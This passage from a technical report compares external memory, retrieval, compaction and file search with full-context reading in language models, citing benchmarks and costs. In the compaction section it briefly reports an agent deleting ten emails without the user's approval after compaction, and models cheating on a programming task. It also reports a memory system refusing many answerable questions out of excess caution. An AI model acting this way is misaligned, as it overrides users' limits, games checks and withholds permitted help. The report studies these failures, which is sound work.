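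The researchers also wrote their own test, StateMemBench, in which facts change and the old value is a tempting wrong answer. With the whole conversation in the prompt, DeepSeek answered 14.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 36.3% for StateMem. Full-context reading scored 13.2% even on the shorter conversations, which contain only about 3,000 tokens. A larger or better window would not fix these errors, because the prompt was already short and contained every fact. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the test suits StateMem unusually well, since the rules that generate its traps resemble the rules StateMem follows.

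STALE also has questions about facts that later messages have made untrue. In tests by Goel and colleagues, full-context reading scored 69.8% on it, ahead of HippoRAG 2 at 56.5%, MilaMem at 56.2%, Mem0 at 48.3% and Letta at 36.4%. STALE's histories were probably about as long as those in LongMemEval-S, where full-context reading came last, so the kind of question can matter as much as the length of the history. A search for a fact may return the old statement without the later message that overrides it, especially if the later message uses different words.

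### Do these studies isolate the hierarchy?

None of these studies compares two systems that differ only in whether they have a hierarchy. HippoRAG 2 beat Letta on every conversational benchmark in the study by Goel and colleagues, but the two systems also store and search text differently. The researchers accessed Letta through an adapter that hid some of its features, such as direct editing of the notes it keeps in the prompt.

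The nearest test is still the one in which Fu and colleagues blocked access to parts of SoMem's memory on LoCoMo. The results by question type show where each part helped:

| Condition | All questions | Single facts | Dates and times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SoMem | 88.96 | 94.53 | 88.16 |
| Original messages only | 86.04 | 92.51 | 85.67 |
| No original messages | 80.32 | 83.35 | 78.50 |
| Full-context reading | 84.22 | 94.17 | 72.59 |

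Without the topic documents, the memory was flat, but the reader could still search the original messages several times. This version scored higher overall than full-context reading and 0.9 to 5.0 points lower than full SoMem (95% interval). The hierarchy therefore seems to help a little, but most of the large gain on dates and times remains without it.

SoMem's loss was larger without the original messages, with an interval of 6.1 to 11.7 points, and its score fell below that of full-context reading. It lost 11 points on single facts, evidently because the summaries left out details that readers needed. Both losses might be smaller in a system built from the start without the missing part.

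Tavakoli and colleagues similarly found that, in the longest histories, LIGHT's search of the original conversation mattered more than its notes. At 10 million tokens, removing the search lowered performance by 8.5%, and removing the notes lowered it by 3.7%. At 100,000 tokens, removing the search made no difference, and removing the notes lowered performance by 1.1%.

The studies provide even less evidence about the position effect. None of them tests the same fact at the start, middle and end of a history and compares full-context reading with memory at each position. They therefore don't show whether memory helps most with facts in the middle or equally with facts everywhere. LongMemEval would suit such an experiment because its histories consist of separate sessions. A researcher could move the session that contains the evidence, adjusting its date where necessary, without changing the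 others.

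## Where does external memory lose facts of its own?

With external memory, a fact reaches the answer only if the system writes it to the store, the search retrieves it, and the reader uses it correctly. Full-context reading requires only the last step, but that step is harder because the prompt is longer.

Suppose a system writes 95% of the facts that matter, its search retrieves 90% of those, and its reader uses 97% of what it receives. These numbers are illustrative. The chance that a fact makes it all the way is

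0.95 × 0.90 × 0.97 ≈ 0.83.

That is much better than a reader that finds 70% of facts in a full window, but much worse than one that finds 96%. Even if retrieval, the weakest stage, were perfect, this system would reach only 92%. To match 96%, each stage would have to succeed about 98.6% of the time.

Questions that need several facts are harder. If a search has an independent 0.9 chance of finding each of four facts, it finds all four only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. In practice the chances are rarely independent. Facts from the same conversation often come back together, which helps, but if the question's wording resembles only one of the four, the search is less likely to find the other three. Full-context reading also gets less reliable as a question needs more facts. With four independent facts, the reader that finds 96% drops to 85%, the one that finds 70% drops to 24%, and the memory system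 drops from 83% to 47%.

*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested four memory systems with questions such as which hats to pack for a trip in mixed weather, after the user had mentioned a fedora, beanies and a bucket hat in separate conversations. Most of the systems failed mainly because the search missed some of the hats. Retrieving more memories helped with these questions but did little for those where a summary had already dropped the detail.

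### Does writing or retrieval lose more?

Yu, Lin and Wu (2026), in *WhenLoss*, separated the two kinds of loss using LongMemEval's labels, which mark the messages that contain the evidence for each question. They gave the same readers four different inputs:

- the most recent 32,000 tokens of the history
- only the messages that contain the evidence
- everything the memory system had stored
- only what the system retrieved for the question

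The drop in score from the evidence alone to the full store measures what was lost in writing, and the further drop to the retrieved part measures what was lost in retrieval. The histories averaged 121,000 tokens, and each system could store only 5,000, or about 4%. Scores are averaged over all 500 questions and three reader models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the evidence alone, the models scored 53%. The table shows how many points each system lost from there.

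| System | What it stores | Lost in writing | Lost in retrieval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim chunks | the latest messages, word for word | 31 | 4 | 18% |
| Extractive summary | messages chosen by fixed rules | 27 | 4 | 22% |
| MemoryBank | memories ranked by importance and age | 23 | 5 | 25% |
| MemWalker | a tree of summaries | 18 | 8 | 27% |
| ReadAgent | the gist of each session | 10 | 8 | 35% |
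| Model-written summary | a summary of each session | 9 | 6 | 38% |
| EPC | evidence for likely questions | 4 | 7 | 42% |

Six of the seven systems lost more in writing than in retrieval, though the difference was small for ReadAgent and the model-written summaries. The exception was EPC, the researchers' own design. It has a model guess five questions someone might later ask about each session, then keeps the messages that would answer them. Its stored text scored 10 points higher than the model-written summaries when a guess resembled the real question and 4 points higher when none did.

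The summaries tended to leave out specific facts while keeping the general topic. In one case, a user planned to move to Seattle around mid-March. The summary mentioned relocation plans without the date, and the reader replied that it didn't know. In another, the user had dropped an advanced Python course, but the summary mentioned only that the user was taking programming courses, and the reader answered yes when asked whether the user was still on the course.

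To check the method, the researchers deliberately damaged one of the systems. As expected, deleting stored entries increased the measured writing loss, and replacing good search results with poor ones increased the measured retrieval loss.

The size of the writing losses depends heavily on the 5,000-token limit. Verbatim chunks lost 31 points because the system discarded about 96% of the history, not because storing messages word for word damages them. When the limit rose to 20,000 tokens, the writing loss for model-written summaries fell from 9 points to 2, and retrieval became the larger source of loss, at 8 points. The absolute scores are low because an answer counted only if it contained the reference answer word for word.

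Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, reached the opposite conclusion. They combined three ways of storing LoCoMo conversations with three ways of searching them, and had GPT-5-mini answer 1,540 questions using the five best matches for each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| What the system stored | Keyword search | Search by meaning | Both, re-ranked by a model |
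|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 59.2 | 77.9 | 81.1 |
| Extracted facts | 49.4 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Session summaries | 62.7 | 70.1 | 73.3 |

On average, the best search method beat the worst by 20 points, mostly because keyword search did poorly, while the best way of storing text beat the worst by about 6. The other two search methods differed by only 4 points on average, less than the 8-point gap between storing original messages and storing summaries with either method. Yuan and colleagues also counted a question as a retrieval failure if the store never contained the necessary detail, so some of the failures they counted as retrieval failures happened when the text was stored.

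The results for original messages are easier to interpret because nothing was lost in writing them to memory. With the best search, retrieval failed on 11.4% of questions, and the reader answered another 7.4% incorrectly despite having relevant text. The success rates were therefore 100% for writing, 88.6% for retrieval, and 91.5% for use when retrieval succeeded. Multiplying them gives the observed 81%.

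The two studies are compatible. A system that has to discard most of a history loses more facts when writing to memory than when retrieving from it, while the reverse is true of a system that keeps everything. Text takes little space to store, so many systems can avoid losing facts in writing by keeping the originals.

However, keeping the originals can make retrieval harder. Garg and colleagues tested a simple system that stored every conversation word for word. It did best on questions about conditions that summaries tend to drop, such as a man drawing maps *only* after a negotiation. It did worst on questions that required several scattered facts, because the store didn't link them.

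### Summaries backed by original records

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Lossy to Verified*, tried to combine the low cost of summaries with the safety of original text. Their system, TierMem, stores the full history in pages of about 1,000 tokens. It also writes short summaries, each linked to the pages it came from. It answers a question in these steps:

1. The search finds the summaries that best match the question.
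2. A small model called the router judges whether they contain enough to answer it.
3. If they do, the reader answers from the summaries alone.
4. If they don't, the system opens the linked pages and, if necessary, searches the rest of the original text in up to three rounds.

For example, one question was which books Joanna had recommended to Nate. The summaries mentioned a fantasy series but not its title, so the router sent the question to the original pages.

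| Method | LoCoMo accuracy | Input tokens per question | LongMemEval accuracy | Input tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 260 | 67.8% | 380 |
| TierMem with router | 85.1% | 3,980 | 75.2% | 4,895 |
| Original text every time | 87.3% | 7,398 | 80.8% | 7,298 |

On LoCoMo, the router recovered about four fifths of the accuracy lost by using summaries alone. On LongMemEval, where the histories are much longer, it recovered a little over half. Zhu and colleagues report that TierMem used 54% fewer input tokens on LoCoMo than reading the original text every time, but the reduction is 46% when the tokens the router reads are included.

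Without the links between summaries and pages, the system had to search all the original text, and its accuracy on the questions the router sent there fell from 81.7% to 77.5%. A summary can therefore help locate a fact it doesn't contain, as long as it covers the right conversation.

Mem0 cannot fall back on the original text. On LongMemEval, it failed on 29.6% of questions because its memory lacked evidence that TierMem could find in that text.

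Losses also build up when a system repeatedly summarises its own summaries, as a model does when it compacts a long session several times. Du calls this summarization drift and gives a hypothetical example in which an instruction never to call the production database directly might survive one summary but disappear by the third. If each round kept a given detail 90% of the time, the detail would survive three rounds 73% of the time and ten rounds 35% of the time.

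### Position effects inside the search

Even when text is stored outside the prompt, the search for it can have a position effect, because the start of a text can influence its embedding more than the rest does.

In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) measured this by joining three to six Wikipedia articles into one document, in every possible order. They compared each document's embedding with the embedding of each of its articles on its own. If position didn't matter, an article would be equally similar to the document wherever it stood. The table gives the average similarity for documents made of three articles, where 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction.

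| Model and language | First article | Second article | Third article |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGTE, English | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| mGTE, German | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| jina-v3, English | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| jina-v3, German | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The first article was always the best represented in the document's embedding. With mGTE in German, that embedding was nearly the same as the first article's own, so a search for something in the second or third article could easily miss the document.

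The researchers traced part of the effect in mGTE to attention. The model takes its embedding from one special token, which attended more to the opening of the text than to any later stretch. When the researchers forced that token to spread its attention evenly, the embedding represented later articles better. But this can't be the whole explanation, because jina-v3 averages over all its tokens and also favoured the first article. The study measured only similarity and did not test how often a search would miss something.

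Yu, Han and Park (2026) tested searches in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* and found that training largely determines which position a search favours. They trained eight models on questions answerable only from the beginning, middle or end of a Wikipedia article. Every model became best at finding answers in the part it had trained on. One of them, ModernBERT-base, scored 43% lower at its worst position than at its best after training on beginnings, but only 9% lower after training on an even mixture of positions. Across the models and tests, an even mixture reduced sensitivity to position by 56% to 87%.

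Ordinary training data is uneven in where the relevant text appears. Yu, Han and Park note that in MS MARCO, a common training set for search models, it is usually near the start of the document. Uneven training data had a similar effect on small reader models.

Cutting text into shorter pieces should help, because each embedding then has less to represent. It may not remove the effect, since the ModernBERT-base figures come from a test with fairly short passages. Adding a keyword search is another safeguard, because in earlier work cited by Yu, Han and Park, keyword search was little affected by where the answer appeared in a document.

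### Does position matter among the retrieved passages?

After the search, the language model gets a list of passages, much like the one in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) tested whether the position effect returns when the model reads this list. They used four open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and questions from three factual question sets.

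In a controlled test, Qwen 2.5 7B received five passages, one with the answer and four that were unlikely to mislead it. Accuracy followed a shallow U-shaped curve, from 80.8% when the answer came first to 79.0% when it came second and 82.7% when it came last. When a strong distractor replaced one of the other four passages and was placed last, accuracy fell to between 71.5% and 73.2%, depending on where the answer was, so a single strong distractor did more harm than the worst answer position.

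A strong distractor was more likely to mislead the model when it appeared at the start or end of the list, which is also where the model made the best use of a correct passage.

In a realistic test, Cuconasu and colleagues gave the models the top five results from an actual search and compared several orders, including one that put the highest-ranked passages in the positions each model used best. None of the orders did significantly better than shuffling. For Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy ranged only from 74.3% to 75.5%. Their explanation is that search engines rank the strongest distractors highly along with the correct passages, so an order that moves the correct passages to good positions tends to move distractors there too. More than 60% of questions had at least one strong distractor among the top ten results.

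This is reassuring for a system that retrieves a few short passages, but less so for other memory systems. With only five passages, the position effect was small even in the controlled test, so a better order couldn't help much. The realistic tests used at most ten passages, whereas systems such as SoMem and TierMem can give the reader many thousands of tokens. The questions also had short factual answers, so the study doesn't show what happens when a reader has to combine passages from different places in the list.

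Position can still matter when reordering the passages doesn't help on average, because a new order could fix some answers and break as many others. *Who is in the Spotlight* (2025) moved the correct evidence among distractors in prompts with text, images or both, and found that performance consistently changed with the evidence's position. The large models of 2026 are less sensitive to position than the ones in either study, at least with 20 passages in English, so for them the quality of the retrieved passages probably matters more than their order.

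### Facts that the reader has but does not use

The last stage can fail even when the search succeeds, and how often it does depends on the task. Yuan and colleagues used mostly straightforward factual questions, and the reader failed to use relevant text on 4% to 8% of them. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) used harder tasks, such as choosing which of several memories was still valid or handling a memory that conflicted with other evidence. For Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem, 61% to 62% of all errors on these tasks came after the system had retrieved the right memory.

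These figures have different denominators, which exaggerates the contrast. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, failures to use retrieved information made up about 39% of all errors with original messages and the best search method.

Facts are especially easy to neglect when the question doesn't mention them. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help with an email that mentions a peanut allergy and later asks for a Thai dish. The assistant suggests pad thai with crushed peanuts. The researchers tested 16 systems on 1,000 such preferences, asking about each preference directly and also setting a task in which it should have affected the answer.

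The best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet with the whole history in its prompt, acted on only about two thirds of the preferences it could recall. External memory helped a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, which acted on 16.3% of the preferences it could recall with the full history and 54.6% with Mem0.

For the memory systems, some of these failures to act on a fact may be failures to retrieve it. The direct question and the task each started a separate search, and a request for a Thai dish resembles a conversation about recipes more than it resembles an email that mentions an allergy. The search for the task could therefore miss the allergy even if the search for the direct question found it.

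### When the reader does not know what is missing

If the search leaves out a fact, nothing in the prompt indicates that the fact exists. A model given the full text could still find a fact it missed by rereading, but rereading the prompt can't recover a fact that the search left out.

In *EdgeMem*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2026) traced 27 failures of existing memory systems from the original messages to the final answer. In one case, the question was who had joined Nate's family in May 2022. CompassMem had stored a note that Nate had introduced his new dog, Max, but its search selected nothing, and the answering model replied that the conversation did not mention it. In another, A-Mem had stored all three pieces of gaming equipment that a man had bought or refurbished, but it retrieved only the headphones, not the mouse or the desk. The second failure is harder for a user to notice because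 nothing in the incomplete list shows that items are missing.

Instructing the reader model to report when evidence is missing makes some silent failures visible, but it also produces false reports that a fact is absent. The researchers' own system, EdgeMem, keeps the original messages and instructs the reader model to refuse if the retrieved ones are insufficient. It correctly refused 92.6% of LoCoMo's trick questions, which have no answer in the conversation, but it also refused 28.0% of the 1,540 questions that did have an answer. These results imply that about half of its refusals were wrong. The share would be higher for a user who mostly asks about things that are in the history.

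EdgeMem scored about 8 points higher on the answerable questions with a looser prompt and the same retrieved messages, so some of the refusals came from excessive caution rather than missing evidence.

TierMem's router is a more active safeguard because it checks the evidence before the reader answers and can start another search. But it has to detect missing facts from summaries that may look complete. On LoCoMo, it caught 72% of the questions that needed the original text. Zhu and colleagues examined 106 questions that the router had let the reader answer from summaries, and that summaries alone had got wrong. For 96 of them, the summaries did not contain the answer. They found that the router often accepted summaries because of superficial keyword matches, so a summary on the right topic could pass the check without containing the fact needed to answer the question.

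## Can a model search a long input instead of reading it whole, and at what cost?

A model can recover from a bad search if the original text is still available and it can search again. Some systems therefore keep the whole input outside the prompt, without summarising it first, and let the model search it with ordinary programming tools. This often costs much less than reading the whole input, and it works on inputs too long for any context window. On short inputs and simple questions, it can be slower and less accurate than reading the whole input.

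### Recursive Language Models

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, describe a system in which the main model never receives the whole input. It works like this:

1. A program stores the input as a variable (a named piece of data) in a Python session that stays open between steps.
2. The model receives the question and a short description of the input, such as its length.
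3. The model writes code to inspect the input. It might print the opening lines, search for a name, or split the text at its headings.
4. The program runs the code and shows the model a shortened version of whatever the code printed, so that the results can't fill the prompt.
5. The code can also send parts of the input to another model, ask a question about each part, and save the answers in new variables.
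6. The model repeats these steps until it has a final answer.

The fifth step makes the system recursive, since a language model is calling language models. Suppose the question is how many jobs the author of *The Great Gatsby* had, and the input is a million characters long. The code can cut the text into ten pieces, ask a model about each piece, then ask a model to combine the ten answers. Each of these answers comes from the original text and addresses the question, unlike a summary written in advance.

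Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5, which could read up to 272,000 tokens, as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini to read parts of the input. The table gives scores out of 100. In OOLONG, a model must classify nearly every entry in a list and then count or compare the labels. In OOLONG-Pairs, it must list all pairs of entries that meet some condition.

| Method | Questions about code (23,000–4.2 million tokens) | Research over 1,000 documents (6–11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
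|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reading directly | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 with compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive system, no calls to other models | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive system | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

Direct reading scored zero on the research questions because none of the inputs fitted in the context window. Only the two OOLONG tests compare searching with reading a text that did fit. The 12-point gain on OOLONG is about six of the 50 tasks. The gain on OOLONG-Pairs is far larger, but that test has only 20 questions, and their answers can be very long lists. A program can assemble such a list, whereas a model reading directly has to write out every item, so some of the gap probably comes from the difficulty of writing the answer.

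OpenCode, an ordinary coding assistant, did slightly better than the recursive system on the first two tests when it had the input in a file. Searching the text seems to be enough when the answer depends on a few documents. The calls to other models mattered more when nearly every entry counted. Without those calls, the recursive system did worse on OOLONG than direct reading.

### Where recursion does worse than reading

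GPT-5 could already find a single needle reliably in RULER's simplest test, which left little for the recursive system to improve. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated that test with two open models, and both did worse with recursion. Each model answered all 20 questions correctly when it read the whole input directly. With the recursive system, DeepSeek v3.2 answered 17 correctly and Kimi K2 answered 18. DeepSeek's average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 seconds.

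Wang also let the models that read the parts start their own recursive searches. DeepSeek then got only 14 questions right and took an average of 344.5 seconds. One question asked for the "magic numbers" in the text, and the model gave the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead. A fault in the question may have contributed, because it asked for the numbers "for unknown", where RULER normally names a word to look up.

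On OOLONG, Kimi K2 scored 86.6% when reading directly and 60.0% with recursion. DeepSeek's score rose from 0% to 42.1%, but Wang found that it had worked out the answers when reading directly and scored zero because it wrote long explanations in the wrong format. Each condition had only 20 questions and one run, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the extra delay with recursion is too large to be due to chance.

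The cost of a recursive search is also hard to predict. With GPT-5 on OOLONG, it averaged $0.43 per question, compared with $0.14 for direct reading, and a few runs cost far more than the rest. Zhang and colleagues had to warn another model, Qwen3-Coder, against making too many calls, because it would otherwise make thousands for basic tasks. Small models often lacked the coding skill to use the system well. Training Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples of recursive searches from unrelated tasks raised its scores by a median of 28%.

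### Searching ordinary files

Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, tested a simpler method. They saved each input as text files and gave the model standard commands for finding words and reading nearby passages. On most tests, the prompt could hold at most 16,000 tokens at a time and was compacted if it filled up. The table compares this method with putting the whole input in the prompt.

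| Test | Claude Opus 4.5: whole input | Search | GPT-5.6 Sol: whole input | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single needle (16,000–500,000 tokens) | 60.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| RULER (256,000 and 500,000) | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
| AA-LCR (about 100,000) | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| LongBench v2 (mixed lengths) | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |

The first two rows probably exaggerate how badly the models read. Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens, which is too small to fit any of the RULER inputs. The needle scores are also suspiciously round, at exactly three fifths and four fifths of 125 questions. A model would get such a score if it failed every question at one or two of five lengths, perhaps because of a limit in the set-up, rather than missing occasional needles.

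The AA-LCR inputs did fit in both models' context windows, and the questions require reasoning across several documents. With search, GPT-5.6 Sol answered only one more question correctly out of 100, while Opus 4.5 answered 19 more. Opus may have benefited partly from writing more before it answered, since it produced about 3,000 tokens per question when searching and fewer than 500 when reading the whole input. A better comparison would have Opus read the whole input and then reason at the same length as when it searched.

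Belcak and colleagues attribute the perfect needle scores partly to words the questions shared with the needles, or to synonyms the model could guess. A file search would have more trouble with NoLiMa's questions, which share almost no words with their needles.

### What compaction loses

A long working session can fill a context window even if the original task was short. The usual response is to compact the earlier text into a summary. As *KVMem* (2026) points out, two different histories can produce the same summary. For example, if the summary includes only the fact that the user arranged a meeting, the model can't determine from it whether the meeting was on Tuesday or Wednesday.

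*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports a test in which Claude was asked about 20 of 2,000 drug facts after all 2,000 were compressed into a summary of about 3,000 characters. Claude answered 8 correctly and replied that it no longer had the information for the other 12. Even 8 correct answers is surprising, because the summary had room for only one or two characters per fact, though Claude may have known some of the answers from training. Few systems would compress text so severely in one step.

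Summaries can also leave out instructions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tracked whether summaries kept three rules against cheating during a programming task that required many compactions. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, even though the models had instructions to keep constraints in each summary. The models varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

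Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A model can often tell from its own files what it was building, but a request not to touch something may exist only in the conversation.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked an AI agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any until told. The agent obeyed at first. After compaction, the user asked it to continue, and it deleted ten emails without approval.

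Ordinary scores can fail to reflect these losses. Salle and colleagues found that raising the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens made little difference to the performance of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models' work remained on disk, where they could reread it. The lost rules also did not explain why models cheated on the programming task, since the cheating began before the first compaction.

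### Notes and searchable earlier windows

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added an experimental alternative to compaction in Codex, its coding assistant. Instead of repeatedly compressing everything into a single summary, Astra can keep notes that carry over from one context window to the next. It can also search its earlier windows for details that the notes leave out, such as a requirement in an old message or a test result. MemGPT had combined notes with searchable messages in 2023. OpenAI planned to make the feature Astra's default within weeks, but the announcement included no test of it. Astra's near-perfect MRCR scores measure retrieval within one window, so they don't show how well the model retrieves details from earlier windows.

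Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) tested a similar idea, GrepMem, in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*. GrepMem summarises the context window when it fills up, but also saves every message and tool result in a text file that the model can search for exact words or patterns. They trained one copy of the small model Qwen3.5-9B to use GrepMem and another to use summaries alone, both with a window of about 33,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

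| Task | Summaries alone | GrepMem |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling exact values | 13.9 | 97.4 |
| Finding and counting log entries | 6.6 | 95.3 |
| Researching three questions together | 38.1 | 46.9 |
| Explaining what happened in an agent's past work | 45.2 | 46.1 |

Searchable history helped a lot when a question needed an exact detail, and used only 19% more tokens on the first two tasks combined. It hardly helped with questions about causes and changes, which summaries tend to preserve, and used 2.3 times as many tokens on them. The gain on the research task is less convincing. Before training, summaries alone scored 45.2% and GrepMem scored 40.9%, so much of the final gap arose because training made the summary version worse.

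Salle and colleagues found no benefit from a comparable feature, which saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the model where to find it. On a task that involved reproducing research papers, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as with summaries alone, while GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. These models could already recover most of what they needed from their working files, and the researchers had not trained them to search the saved history. The models may also not have known what to look for. As *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out, a model that doesn't know what compaction removed has little reason to search for it.

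Anthropic tested another form of external memory when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It let the model keep notes in files while playing *Slay the Spire*, a deck-building card game. The files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's, but Anthropic did not report the size of either gain. The result suggests that Fable 5 makes better use of its own notes, but playing a game well is different from finding a fact. Anthropic also did not compare the notes with keeping the full history in the prompt.

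### Accuracy per token

Retrieval can use far fewer tokens than reading the whole input with only a modest loss of accuracy, at least when a weak model writes the answers. *ZenBrain* (Bering, 2026) compared retrieval with full-context reading on LongMemEval's 500 questions, using GPT-4o-mini. The model answered 52.2% correctly with the full context, which took an average of 105,669 input tokens per question. With retrieval, it answered 47.7% correctly using an average of 963 tokens, about 110 times fewer. At Astra's price of $10 per million input tokens, those prompts would cost about $1.06 and $0.01. If the accuracy stayed the same, each extra correct answer from full-context reading would cost about $23.

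ZenBrain is Bering's own seven-layer memory system, but this experiment tested only a simple retrieval component. Letta and Mem0 scored 48.4% and 47.2% in the same comparison, so the result gives little evidence about the value of ZenBrain's hierarchy. The token counts also leave out the work of building the memory.

A stronger model might gain much more from the full history. *Chain-of-Memory* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 89.2% of LongMemEval's questions correctly when given the full history. That is 37 points above GPT-4o-mini's full-context score. Differences in grading could explain part of the gap, but GPT-4o-mini probably handled long histories poorly. The 4.5-point loss from retrieval may therefore not apply to the models of late 2026.

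### A price example, with and without caching

Suppose a user asks Astra questions about a history of 1,000,000 tokens, a round number slightly above Astra's input limit of 922,000. Reading the whole history would cost $10 per question, while reading a 50,000-token selection would cost $0.50.

Selecting what to read may first require building a memory. If Astra reads the history once and writes 100 summaries of 200 tokens each, the reading costs $10 and the 20,000 output tokens cost $1, at the launch rate of $50 per million. Each question then costs $0.50, compared with $10 for reading the full history. Using a memory is more expensive for one question, at $11.50, but cheaper in total for two or more.

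Caching can make repeated readings cheaper, because a provider can save the results of processing the start of a prompt and charge less when the next prompt begins with the same text. Belcak and colleagues list cached input at a tenth of the normal price for both Claude Opus 4.5 ($0.50 instead of $5 per million tokens) and GPT-5.6 Sol ($0.40 instead of $4). OpenAI charges separate cache rates for Astra. If cached input for Astra is also a tenth of the normal price, the first reading costs $10 and each later one costs $1, so n readings cost 9 + n dollars.

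| Questions | Full context, no cache | Full context, cached | Memory with summaries | Searching the original files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $10 | $11.50 | $0.50 |
| 2 | $20 | $11 | $12 | $1 |
| 4 | $40 | $13 | $13 | $2 |
| 10 | $100 | $19 | $16 | $5 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $109 | $61 | $50 |

These totals exclude the cost of writing answers and any extra charge for saving text in the cache. With caching, memory breaks even at four questions instead of just after one. Using a cheaper model to build the memory reduces the number of questions needed to break even. At GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, the same summaries would cost $4.40, and memory would be cheaper from the first question.

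Caches expire, so the savings also depend on how close together the questions are. Someone who asks ten questions in an hour might pay the cached price for nine of them, while someone who asks one a month would probably pay $10 each time. Compaction also reduces the savings, because it changes the start of the prompt and the provider charges full price to process the new version.

Searching the original files is the cheapest option in the table because it requires no summaries, but the table assumes that the model reads only 50,000 tokens per question. Five uncached calls of that size would cost $2.50, more than the $1 for rereading the whole cached history. At list prices, Belcak and colleagues' file searches cut the cost of running GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-LCR from $37.60 to $11.60, but raised it on LongBench v2 from $79.20 to $90.20. Their largest reported saving, 233-fold on the needle test,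 assumes that providers would charge less for shorter prompts; at actual prices, the saving was 70-fold.

The cost of running models gives that assumption some support. On three open models, Belcak and colleagues found that generating text with a 256,000-token window cost 3.6 to 7 times as much per token as with a 16,000-token window. Customers who pay a flat rate per token don't see this difference on their bills. Memory systems can also be slow, and some that Goel and colleagues tested took many minutes to process a single history.
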